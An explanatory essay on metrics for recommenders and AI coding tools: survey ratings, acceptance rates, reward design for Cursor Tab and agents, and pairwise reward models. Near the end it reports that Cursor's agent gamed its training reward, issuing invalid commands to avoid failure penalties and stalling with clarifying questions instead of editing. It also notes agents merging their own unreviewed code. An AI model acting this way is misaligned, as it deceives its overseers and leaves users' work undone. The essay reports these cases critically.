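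In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone selects trustworthy posts, because the ordinary feeds also demoted poor content. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality. At Facebook, users were more likely to consider a post "bad for the world" if it was among those with the widest reach.

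Survey models have had far smaller effects on retention. When Bakhshi and colleagues added their model to the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three for every 10,000. The margin of error was 0.026 percentage points, so the true effect may be close to zero. Likes rose by 0.169%, skips fell by 0.188%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. In a 2025 preprint, they called the improvements in engagement and retention "substantial", but they dropped that word from the published version. At Kuaishou, seven-day retention rose by about 0.04%.

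Comparing these figures directly with the effect of a chronological feed would be unfair, because the chronological feed experiments remove nearly the whole ranking system, while the survey experiments add a single term to a system that engineers have spent years improving. Still, the gains are small enough that survey predictions alone are unlikely to transform a service.

Short tests can also be misleading. For a random group of users, Facebook removed many of the content-quality terms from its ranking, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months. Tests of a week at Kuaishou or two weeks at Meta may therefore be too short to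 show whether better recommendations bring people back.

Bakhshi and colleagues also tested which survey answers help predict whether someone will return the next day. A model using the person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, along with details of the video and user, predicted correctly for 78.0% of people. Adding people's stated likelihood of returning for similar posts raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding their answers about whether the video was worth their time left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding their answers about how well it matched their interests brought it to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

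Users' own forecasts were most informative when the platform had little record of their activity. For these users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

Asking people whether they will return naturally helps predict whether they do. The size of the improvement is more surprising, because one short video among many should have little influence on what someone does tomorrow. The answer probably reflects the person, such as her plans or her attachment to the app, as well as the video. She might also expect to return out of habit and wish that she wouldn't. The question about time well spent is closer to a reflective rating, but it did not improve the forecast.

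That result is compatible with Meta's report that ranking by predicted interest improved retention, because what predicts retention can differ from what causes it. A person's habits may already tell a platform most of what it can know about whether she will open the app tomorrow, so her opinion of one video adds little to the prediction. Showing her better videos every day could still make her return more often, but only an experiment can establish that. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms had found that predictions for at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but others had not. As of 2024, the researchers knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

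Retention is only a stand-in for value to users. People return to a service out of habit, because their friends use it, or because they have no good alternative. Platforms also profit directly from retention, which gives them a reason to prefer survey questions that predict it, even if other questions would better measure what users value. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that users benefit in the longer run.

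### Satisfaction with the whole service

Platforms have found it hard to make people more satisfied with a service as a whole by improving its recommendations. Two of the companies at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to judge changes to their products, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, and the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Six months later, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those without it.

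Answers about individual posts are easier to change. Facebook once added a model that predicted dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post. Favorable answers about whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The improvement came from a behavioral signal that Facebook had neglected in its ranking, so a platform can sometimes get closer to people's judgments by using more of the behavior it observes.

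Overall satisfaction hardly moves, possibly because recommendations matter less to people than their friends, the app's design or its advertisements. The surveys may also be too noisy, which was Facebook's view of its own measures of sentiment. Or the changes may have been too small, because experiments mostly compare slightly different versions of a ranking. No platform at the workshop reported trying a ranking designed to find excellent items at the cost of more failures, so these results can't show how users would respond to one.

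An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Several platforms often saw large differences by country, age and frequency of use, but others rarely did. If a ranking gave fans of niche videos something they loved and barely changed everyone else's feed, a survey of all users might show little difference.

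## How a satisfaction survey can set the bar too low

A survey can help a service find excellent items only if people answer differently about them than about acceptable ones, and often they don't. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get any answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Survey researchers call this a *ceiling effect*. If a decent video already gets the top answer, a superb one can't score higher.

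Participants considered "worth your time" a low bar that doesn't distinguish videos somewhat worth watching from those very much worth watching. A 15-second clip only has to be mildly amusing to be worth 15 seconds. The low bar may help explain why Facebook could improve answers to the "worth your time" question just by predicting dislikes, and why the answers didn't help Meta forecast who would return.

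In 2018 YouTube used a survey with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A viewer who found a video just fine would probably choose "good", which leaves three answers for better videos. The drawback is that the survey gives less detail about bad videos, since "not good" covers both dull and offensive ones.

A platform may also choose a survey question for reasons unrelated to excellence. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen that way should be useful for finding bad posts, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be useful for finding outstanding ones.

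### An experiment with the wording

The best evidence on wording comes from a freelance marketplace. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyzes a 90-day experiment in which clients who had just finished a job saw one extra, private question about the freelancer. The marketplace randomly assigned nearly 59,000 clients to different versions of the question, each with six answer choices.

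| Question | Lowest and highest answers | Mean, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0 and 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating | "Terrible" and "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with others hired | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" and "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Comparison with expectations | "Much worse than I expected" and "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

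When the answer choices were numbers, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, but when they were words, the top answer never got more than 35.8%. The first two versions asked exactly the same question, so the difference came entirely from the answer labels. Garg and Johari conclude that people on today's platforms give the top number to any acceptable experience and use the lower numbers to show how bad an unacceptable one was.

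The verbal answers also predicted rehiring better. Freelancers rated 5 were 1.18 times as likely as average to be rehired by the same client, while those rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. Clients who gave any number below 5 almost never rehired the freelancer. The numeric scale therefore identified failures well, but freelancers who received a 5 ranged from adequate to exceptional.

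Other details of the wording mattered less. Telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score barely changed the mean answer to the comparison question (3.78 instead of 3.76). Putting the answer options in random order lowered the mean to 3.46, because clients tended to favor whichever option came first.

Better labels may help less with videos, because a viewer has no relationship with most of the videos she sees that would make a low rating awkward, as it may be for a client rating someone she has worked with. Labels can also become less effective over time. Ratings on the new questions did not rise noticeably during the test, but Garg and Johari estimate that a client's ratings may rise by a point after she has given 100 of them.

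### Turning five answers into two

Even when people use the whole scale, engineers often *binarize* the answers, or reduce them to yes or no, before training a model. Meta binarized its five-point survey on interests to make modeling easier and reduce noise. Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative. They dropped neutral answers because including them made the model 2.3% worse at separating positive from negative answers. YouTube's valued watchtime counts four and five stars the same.

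*USM* describes a TikTok model meant to limit bad experiences. The model predicts whether a viewer will choose "I don't like it", so it treats "Neither like nor dislike it" the same as "I like it". Li and colleagues describe a survey at Kuaishou whose highest answer is "Satisfied". A company that reduces five-point answers to two categories can go back to the original answers, but Kuaishou can't tell from its survey which satisfied viewers were delighted.

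Engineers have good reasons to count both 4s and 5s as a "yes." Merging them removes differences in how freely people give the top answer. A yes-or-no model also produces a probability, which is easy to add to a formula that already contains the probabilities of likes and skips. And the top answer alone may provide too few examples to learn from. If only 5% of people choose it, 1,000 responses contain 50 examples.

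But scarce data can also be a reason to keep the full scale, because each graded answer carries more information. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve with a known spread, and a platform wants to estimate an item's average. If it records only whether each person's satisfaction is above the midpoint of the curve, 100 answers estimate the average about as precisely as 64 exact scores. If 80% of people are above the cutoff, 100 answers are equivalent to only about 49 exact scores. Reducing five-point answers to two categories loses less in practice, since a five-point answer is less precise than an exact score.

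Binarizing therefore makes sense only if the difference between a 4 and a 5 is mostly noise. The freelance experiment suggests that the difference is more than noise when the top answer is well worded. The retention forecast by Bakhshi and colleagues also suggests that the top answer matters, because "very likely" was the strongest positive signal for people with little history on the platform. Their ranking model then merged "very likely" with "likely". However, part of the signal may reflect the person more than the video.

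Binarizing isn't the only option. As Christakopoulou and colleagues note, a satisfaction model can instead predict the raw score.

### Three items and five ways to score them

Suppose everyone who rates item A gives it a 4. Item B gets a 5 from 60% of people and a 3 from the other 40%. Item C also gets a 5 from 60%, but the rest give it a 1. The *top-box share* is the fraction of people who choose the highest answer.

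| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 4s and 5s | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of 4s and 5s, leaving out 3s | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of 3s, 4s and 5s | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Top-box share | 0% | 60% | 60% |

A service that counts 4s and 5s as successes ranks A first, even though B has a higher mean and nobody gives A a 5. The service now uses considered judgments instead of clicks, but it still recommends the item that everyone finds fairly good. The formula for the chance of acceptance applies here too, with the bar set at the level of value where people start to answer 4.

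A and B tie if the service leaves out neutral answers, as Bakhshi and colleagues did, because that removes everyone who was lukewarm about B from the data. A and B also tie if the service counts only dislikes, as TikTok's model does.

Comparing recommendations by their mean rating also relies on an unstated assumption that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. B is better than A only if the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than two thirds as much as the step from 3 to 4. If a 3 means that a viewer felt cheated and a 5 is only slightly better than a 4, A is the better recommendation.

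### Ways to measure excellence

Ranking by top-box share would put B ahead of A, but it can't distinguish B from C, which 40% of people hate. Its high bar favors items with a wide spread. It also needs a lot of data. To reliably distinguish a top-box share of 35% from one of 30%, a platform would need about 1,400 answers per item (assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, each video would need more than 14 million views. In practice, a platform would have to predict the share from answers about other videos. The measure also fails if people give the top answer by default, as they did on the freelance marketplace's numerical scale.

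If a model predicts the full distribution of answers, the service doesn't have to choose one cutoff in advance. It could rank items by the chance of a 5 and exclude any with more than a 10% chance of a 1, which would keep B and remove C. This approach still depends on what people mean by each answer, and it needs even more data because some answers are rare. If 2% of people give a 1, 1,000 responses contain only about 20 examples of the failures the service most wants to avoid.

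Pinterest collected the kind of data this would require. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues asked users "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" and gathered at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images. Ratings varied most for art, which made up most of both the 200 best-rated and the 200 worst-rated images. The researchers trained a model to predict which of two images had the higher average rating, rather than to model the variation in ratings. They required a larger gap between the model's scores when the averages were more certain.

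Comparing images in pairs turned 5,000 images into about 2.5 million training examples, but those pairs contain no information beyond the 5,000 sets of ratings. The model also learns the taste of the average user, so an image that some people love and others dislike gets a middling score. The averages are also imprecise. With ten ratings each, B would have a higher average than A 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and lose 17% of the time.

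Another option is to survey people the next day or the next month, once the first impression has faded. But *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) argues that answers are more valid when people give them soon after the experience, and Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed viewers immediately to limit memory errors. Both approaches can be right, since an immediate rating is a better measure of how a video felt and a delayed one of whether it mattered.

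Delayed ratings favor striking items over soothing ones, which people may enjoy just as much and forget. The platform also has to wait for them, and it loses the answers of anyone who has forgotten the item or left the service. They suit films much better than short videos, because someone who watched 200 clips yesterday will remember almost none of them.

Asking whether someone would recommend an item to a friend sets a higher bar than asking whether she liked it, because a bad recommendation may embarrass her. The Net Promoter Score, a common measure in marketing, uses this question with a scale from 0 to 10. It subtracts the percentage of people who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10, so unlike top-box share it penalizes failures. It needs about as much data as other single-question surveys. But the answer depends on her friends' tastes as well as her own. She may love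 a documentary about medieval bookbinding but know nobody else who would enjoy it, so the measure undervalues niche items.

The measure closest to the original complaint is a comparison with the best alternative. "Best Freelancer I've Hired" is one such measure. It requires earlier hires to compare against, which is why the experiment left out clients who had finished fewer than two jobs. It also sets a much higher bar for experienced users. If the quality of the films a person sees varies at random, the tenth has a 10% chance of being her best so far, and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. Heavy users would almost never give the top answer, so a platform would need very many responses to learn anything from it.

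More seriously, people can compare an item only with others they have seen. If a service has always recommended tolerable films, the best of them is still only tolerable. To learn whether something better was available, the service would have to show some viewers its first choice and others a randomly chosen alternative, then compare their ratings, which would mean giving some viewers worse films.

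### Who answers and how they use the scale

All of these measures depend on who responds. Suppose people who would give B a 5 are twice as likely to answer as everyone else. B's top-box share then rises from 60% to 75% and its mean from 4.2 to 4.5, while A's scores stay the same because everyone gives A the same rating. Weighting the answers corrects this only to the extent that the platform can predict who responds.

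An item's audience may also consist mostly of fans. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal viewers typically give glowing survey responses, especially about YouTube stars. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told the magazine that the five latest videos on a channel accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Surveying people who don't usually watch a channel would be a better test of its videos.

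Viewers can also sabotage a video by coordinating negative survey responses, as Fortune noted. Surveying randomly chosen viewers limits the damage, since saboteurs can't decide when the platform will ask them.

People in some countries are more willing than people in others to choose the extremes of a rating scale. In TikTok's survey model, the three most important features for predicting answers were language, region and device type. Language and region may reflect real differences in taste or in the videos available, as well as habits of answering. Bakhshi and colleagues had their questions translated into local languages and back to check that the meaning hadn't changed, but this can't ensure that "very likely" expresses the same enthusiasm in every country.

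These answering habits have little effect when a service ranks items for one person, because they affect all her predicted answers in much the same way, but they can distort comparisons between items with different audiences. If equally happy viewers choose the top answer 50% of the time in one country and 25% in another, a film popular mainly in the first will get nearly twice the share of top answers as an equally liked film popular mainly in the second.

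Comparing answers only within each country would remove this distortion. Kapil and colleagues made a similar adjustment for topics, comparing images only with others in the same category, partly because home decor got higher ratings in general. But the adjustment also hides real differences. If a service's recommendations are worse in one country, comparing viewers there only with each other makes those recommendations look average.

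## Code completion trained and ranked on acceptance

When a programmer using AI code completion pauses, the assistant shows suggested code in gray after the cursor. She presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it, making this choice throughout the day. Companies use these decisions to choose which suggestions to show and to train the models that write them. Part of a suggestion's value is easier to measure than a film's, because researchers can check how much of the code she keeps and how long her task takes.

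Suppose each line of a suggestion is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a programmer rejects the whole suggestion if any line is wrong. She then accepts a one-line suggestion 90% of the time and a ten-line suggestion 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). On average, she gets 0.9 lines from the one-line suggestion and 3.5 from the ten-line suggestion. Ranking by the chance of acceptance puts the one-line suggestion first, although the ten-line suggestion yields nearly four times as much code on average.

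Short suggestions can still be better. If the assistant offered the same ten lines one at a time, the programmer would accept nine on average and write the tenth herself. She would read ten lines either way, but she would stop to decide ten times instead of once. The single long suggestion is better only if each stop takes more effort than writing about 0.61 lines. The acceptance rate doesn't measure that effort or the amount of code she gets.

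### Raising the rate by showing less

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate without improving any of its suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 535 programmers at Microsoft who were writing Python with GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool. They used the August 2022 version, which was far weaker than today's tools. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept each suggestion, then estimated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden those with a low predicted chance of acceptance.

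Hiding 52.9% of the suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to an estimated 45.6%. The researchers expected this to be an overestimate, and their other figures imply about 38%. Programmers would have accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, or 46 of the 529 hidden out of every 1,000. They would have accepted 179 of the remaining 471. The filter would have raised the acceptance rate by more than two thirds, but it would also have hidden a fifth of the 225 suggestions that programmers would otherwise have accepted.

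Hiding suggestions can still save time, because programmers have to read the bad ones too. Mozannar and colleagues derive the chance of acceptance below which a suggestion isn't worth showing:

$$P^* = \frac{T_{\text{check}}+T_{\text{wait}}}{T_{\text{write}}-T_{\text{edit}}}$$

The numerator is the time the programmer spends checking the suggestion and waiting for it. The denominator is the time she would need to write the code herself, minus the time she would spend editing the suggestion if she accepted it.

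For example, suppose she can check a one-line suggestion in 3 seconds and would need 10 seconds to write the line herself. If there is no waiting or editing, the suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 30%. A ten-line suggestion might take 15 seconds to check and 10 to edit but save her 100 seconds of writing, so its threshold is only 17%. A single 25% cutoff would hide some long suggestions that save time and show some short ones that waste it.

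The researchers used predicted acceptance alone because they could not estimate the times well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion. They also caution that their evaluation was retrospective, that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, and that only a user study could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

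A live test at JetBrains, which makes programming software, had a better outcome. According to JetBrains' *AI Code Completion*, the company added a small filter to its completion tool without changing the model that writes the suggestions. The acceptance rate rose by about 50% and explicit cancellations fell by about 40%, while the share of code written by completion held steady. Users got as much code with fewer interruptions, although the model was no better at writing it.

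Acceptance also depends heavily on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in length or in similarity to the surrounding code. The most important predictors were how often the developer had accepted suggestions in the past week and which version of the editing software they used. The researchers note that logs can't capture what matters most, whether a suggestion fits what the developer is trying to do.

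In a smaller study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from ordinary usage data. Adding the programmers' own descriptions of what they were doing at each moment raised accuracy to 84%. A model trained on acceptances may therefore learn more about when people are willing to accept a suggestion than about which suggestions are good.

### Choosing among correct suggestions

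A filter only controls whether a suggestion is shown. Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They suspected this would favor short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole.

The experiment used 164 Python problems whose known solutions were typically about seven lines long. For each problem, the solution was cut off at every possible point, and a model trained on Copilot acceptances chose among the fragments. Every fragment was correct as far as it went, so the best choice was the complete solution.

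When the prompt already included some lines of the solution, the model favored a fragment no longer than the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the 164 problems. If its choices had been spread evenly across all lengths, about 33 would have been that short. In at least 40 problems it chose only the first token, a word or part of one, which would save a programmer almost nothing. When the prompt contained only a task description, its choices were spread about evenly across all lengths.

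The researchers call this "some evidence" of a bias and give two reasons for caution. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, which may have been mostly short. It also scored each fragment from a numerical summary of the text, and a language model fine-tuned on the same data might have scored them differently. The experiment shows that the bias can arise but doesn't measure how strong it would be in a current product.

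In practice, long suggestions don't always have a lower acceptance rate. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta added multi-line suggestions to its internal completion tool. Programmers accepted 29% of single-line suggestions and the same share of multi-line ones. One likely reason is that the tool offered multi-line suggestions only in certain places, such as the end of a block of code, where they would not displace the code the programmer was working on.

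Only 16% of the suggestions were multi-line, but they supplied 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. An accepted multi-line suggestion therefore contained nearly four times as much text as an accepted single-line one, a difference the acceptance rate doesn't reflect. Adding multi-line suggestions raised the share of keystrokes saved from 9% to 13%, and a better model then raised it to 17%.

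Dunay and colleagues also found that a useful change can lower the acceptance rate. When they made the tool faster, it showed 26% more suggestions and programmers accepted 17% more in total, but the acceptance rate fell slightly. A team that judged changes only by acceptance rate might have rejected this one.

### Acceptance and productivity

There was once a good case for using the acceptance rate. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with data on their use of the tool. Of all the measures tested, including whether accepted code stayed in the file, the acceptance rate best predicted how productive people felt. But the correlation was only 0.24, so it explained about 6% of the variation. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, treated a rising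 acceptance rate as important evidence that the tool was helping.

A later experiment found that higher acceptance did not mean more time saved. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants short programming tasks, with help from one of seven models or none. People accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from the smaller, weaker CodeLlama-7b. Yet people with the larger model, as completion or chat, finished each task about 64 seconds faster than people without AI, who took 400 seconds on average. Those with the smaller model took 10 seconds longer than people without AI.

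Neither the difference in acceptance between the two models nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that acceptance favors the less useful model. But accepted code from the larger model was more likely to remain in the file over the next minute. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with normal formatting, then delete it.

The two studies can be reconciled because Ziegler and colleagues compared users of the same tool and asked how productive they felt, whereas the experiment compared different models and timed the work. Acceptance also agreed with people's opinions in the experiment, since they rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful. Acceptance may be a better guide to how helpful a tool feels than to how much time it saves.

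Acceptance rates can be considerably lower when they count only the code people keep. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports on a tool that writes instructions for configuring computer systems. Users initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% after excluding those they edited by half or more. About a quarter of the accepted suggestions therefore needed heavy rewriting.

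### GitHub's change of metric

GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledged that this could favor "a high volume of simple and short suggestions", which did not match what developers needed. GitHub also began optimizing for other measures, including accepted-and-retained characters, which counts only suggested text that stays in the code. Its new model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

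In the line-by-line example, counting retained text puts the ten-line suggestion first, but it also rewards unnecessary length. GitHub trained the new model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards given to its outputs. An early version tended to write long completions with too many comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how the code runs. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments.

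GitHub did not publish its reward formula, but the example shows how comments could inflate a count of retained text. Suppose five of the ten lines are harmless comments that never cause a rejection. Only the five lines of code can now go wrong, so the programmer accepts the suggestion 59% of the time and keeps 5.9 lines on average, up from 3.5. But she gets only about 3.0 lines of working code, fewer than before. Rewarding retained characters can also favor twenty clumsy lines over five elegant ones that do the same job.

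### How Cursor's reward sets a minimum chance of acceptance

Cursor is an AI code editor whose Tab model predicts the user's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains this model directly on users' decisions. The goal was for the model to learn when to suggest nothing, instead of relying on a separate filter. Copilot used such a filter in 2022 to skip any suggestion that scored below 15%.

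In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower. To set a different minimum $\tau$, the company could use rewards of $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$. A minimum of 25% is right if showing a bad suggestion does a third as much harm as withholding a good one.

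The model learns by varying its suggestions and becoming more likely to repeat the kinds that earn high rewards. The method works only with feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before the next training step. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor gets plenty of feedback because the Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

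The 25% minimum determines whether to show a suggestion. Among suggestions above it, the simplified reward is still highest for the one most likely to be accepted. The table applies this reward to the line-by-line example. The last column multiplies the reward by the number of lines, one simple way to account for size.

| Lines suggested | Chance of acceptance | Expected lines accepted | Simplified reward | Reward multiplied by lines |
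|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 | −0.13 | −2.57 |

The simplified reward favors a single line. Multiplying that reward by the suggestion's length makes five lines the best choice. Nine or ten lines would maximize the expected number of accepted lines, but the best choice is shorter because the penalty for rejection now also grows with length. That is reasonable if a long wrong suggestion wastes more of the programmer's time than a short one. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, but they don't give the formula.

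The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before. GitHub reported similar changes in 2025 for a Copilot feature that also predicts a programmer's next edit. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the number of opportunities to make a suggestion did not change.

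| Change | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot filter (estimate from 2022 data) | −53% | +69% | −20% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +18% | +10% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −19% | +23% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24% | +26% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Only the April release clearly gave programmers more suggestions they wanted. The other live releases mostly reduced interruptions, which developers had asked for. GitHub also reported that programmers hid suggestions less often after each of its releases. But a higher acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a model writes better code or shows less of it. The number of accepted suggestions also wouldn't reflect any improvement in the length or quality of each one.

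Cognition, which owns the rival editor Windsurf, made a similar criticism in February 2026. Its *Windsurf Tab v2* argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, because a company could raise it by showing only obvious suggestions, perhaps once an hour. Cognition instead kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase how much code its tool saved people from writing. Its new model predicted 54% more characters at a time with the same acceptance rate.

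Cognition also found that some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model "not bold enough", and it now lets users choose how aggressive they want suggestions to be. GitHub heard equally conflicting complaints about its feature. If people differ this much in how much interruptions bother them, a single minimum chance of acceptance for showing a suggestion will be too low for some and too high for others.

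### Agents that do whole tasks

By 2026, accepting single suggestions had become a smaller part of programming. JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. The developers reported that, on average, AI agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. An agent takes a request such as "add a search page", edits several files, runs the program and reports the result.

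Cursor judges its agent partly by its "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code that remains after fixed periods of time (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). The company also has a language model read the user's next message to judge whether she was satisfied. The agent probably did its job if she moves on to the next feature, but probably didn't if she pastes in an error message.

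Both measures are harder to satisfy than acceptance with the Tab key, because bad code has time to cause trouble. But code can still meet them without being excellent. It may remain in a project because it is adequate or because nobody has looked at it again, and a developer may move on to the next feature before she discovers that the last one will be hard to maintain.

Another measure is whether developers *merge* an agent's pull requests, meaning that they add its proposed changes to the shared code. Cursor (2026) reports that in June, about a third of single-request conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those pull requests. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, but developers merged only 59% of them.

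About 22% of the short conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. People may use long conversations for different work, so these figures don't show that extra turns caused the difference.

A merge doesn't always mean that another person approved the code, either. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, examined 268 merged pull requests from agents in July and August and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. An earlier edition, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), warns that a high merge rate with little review means agents are merging their own work. The samples are small, and the count leaves out developers who read the code before submitting it under their own names. Still, a merge rate is weak evidence of quality if the agent can approve its own changes.

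Companies also test agents on tasks with known standards of success. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from real sessions, and Epoch AI notes that it reports correctness along with cost and the number of steps. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* observes that most teams judge agents by how many tests pass. It recommends also checking specific behavior, such as whether an agent ran the tests before submitting its work. These checks don't depend on a user's patience or mood, but two programs can pass the same tests even if one is much easier to understand and extend.

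Besides measuring its agent this way, Cursor now trains it on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The training also led the agent to exploit two gaps in the reward. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor closed this gap by counting those examples as failures.

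The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, so Cursor changed the reward. The simplified reward for the Tab model also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But when she has asked an agent to do a job, an unnecessary question wastes her time and leaves the job undone.

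The same team expects agents to work for hours between messages from the user, who will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. The team expects this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. It may well show more reliably whether the agent succeeded, but one acceptance will cover hundreds of decisions about the code, some excellent and others barely adequate.

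## What pairwise comparisons hide from an assistant's reward model

An agent's user judges one result on its own, but the reward models behind general assistants typically learn from pairwise comparisons. Comparisons seem to fix the main fault of acceptance, since someone who would accept either a decent answer or an excellent one will still pick the excellent one when she sees both. A single choice doesn't show how much better the excellent answer is. Many choices together can, but whether they do depends largely on whether they come from one person or many.

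### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers adjust the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of $\ln(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))})$ over all comparisons, where $r$ is the model's score, $y^+$ is the answer the person picked and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.05 to the sum if the model scored the picked answer 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it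 scored the rejected answer 3 points higher.

The developers then train the assistant to maximize

$$E[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the assistant before this stage and $\pi$ is the assistant in training. The KL divergence measures how far the new assistant's answers have moved from the old one's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, the answer with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so small errors in the reward can decide almost every answer the assistant gives.

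### What one person's mistakes reveal

Suppose one person makes all the comparisons, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her own values in place of the rewards. If she prefers one answer to another with probability $p$, the gap in value between them is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Gölz and colleagues note that enough such comparisons would recover all her values, up to a constant added to every one.

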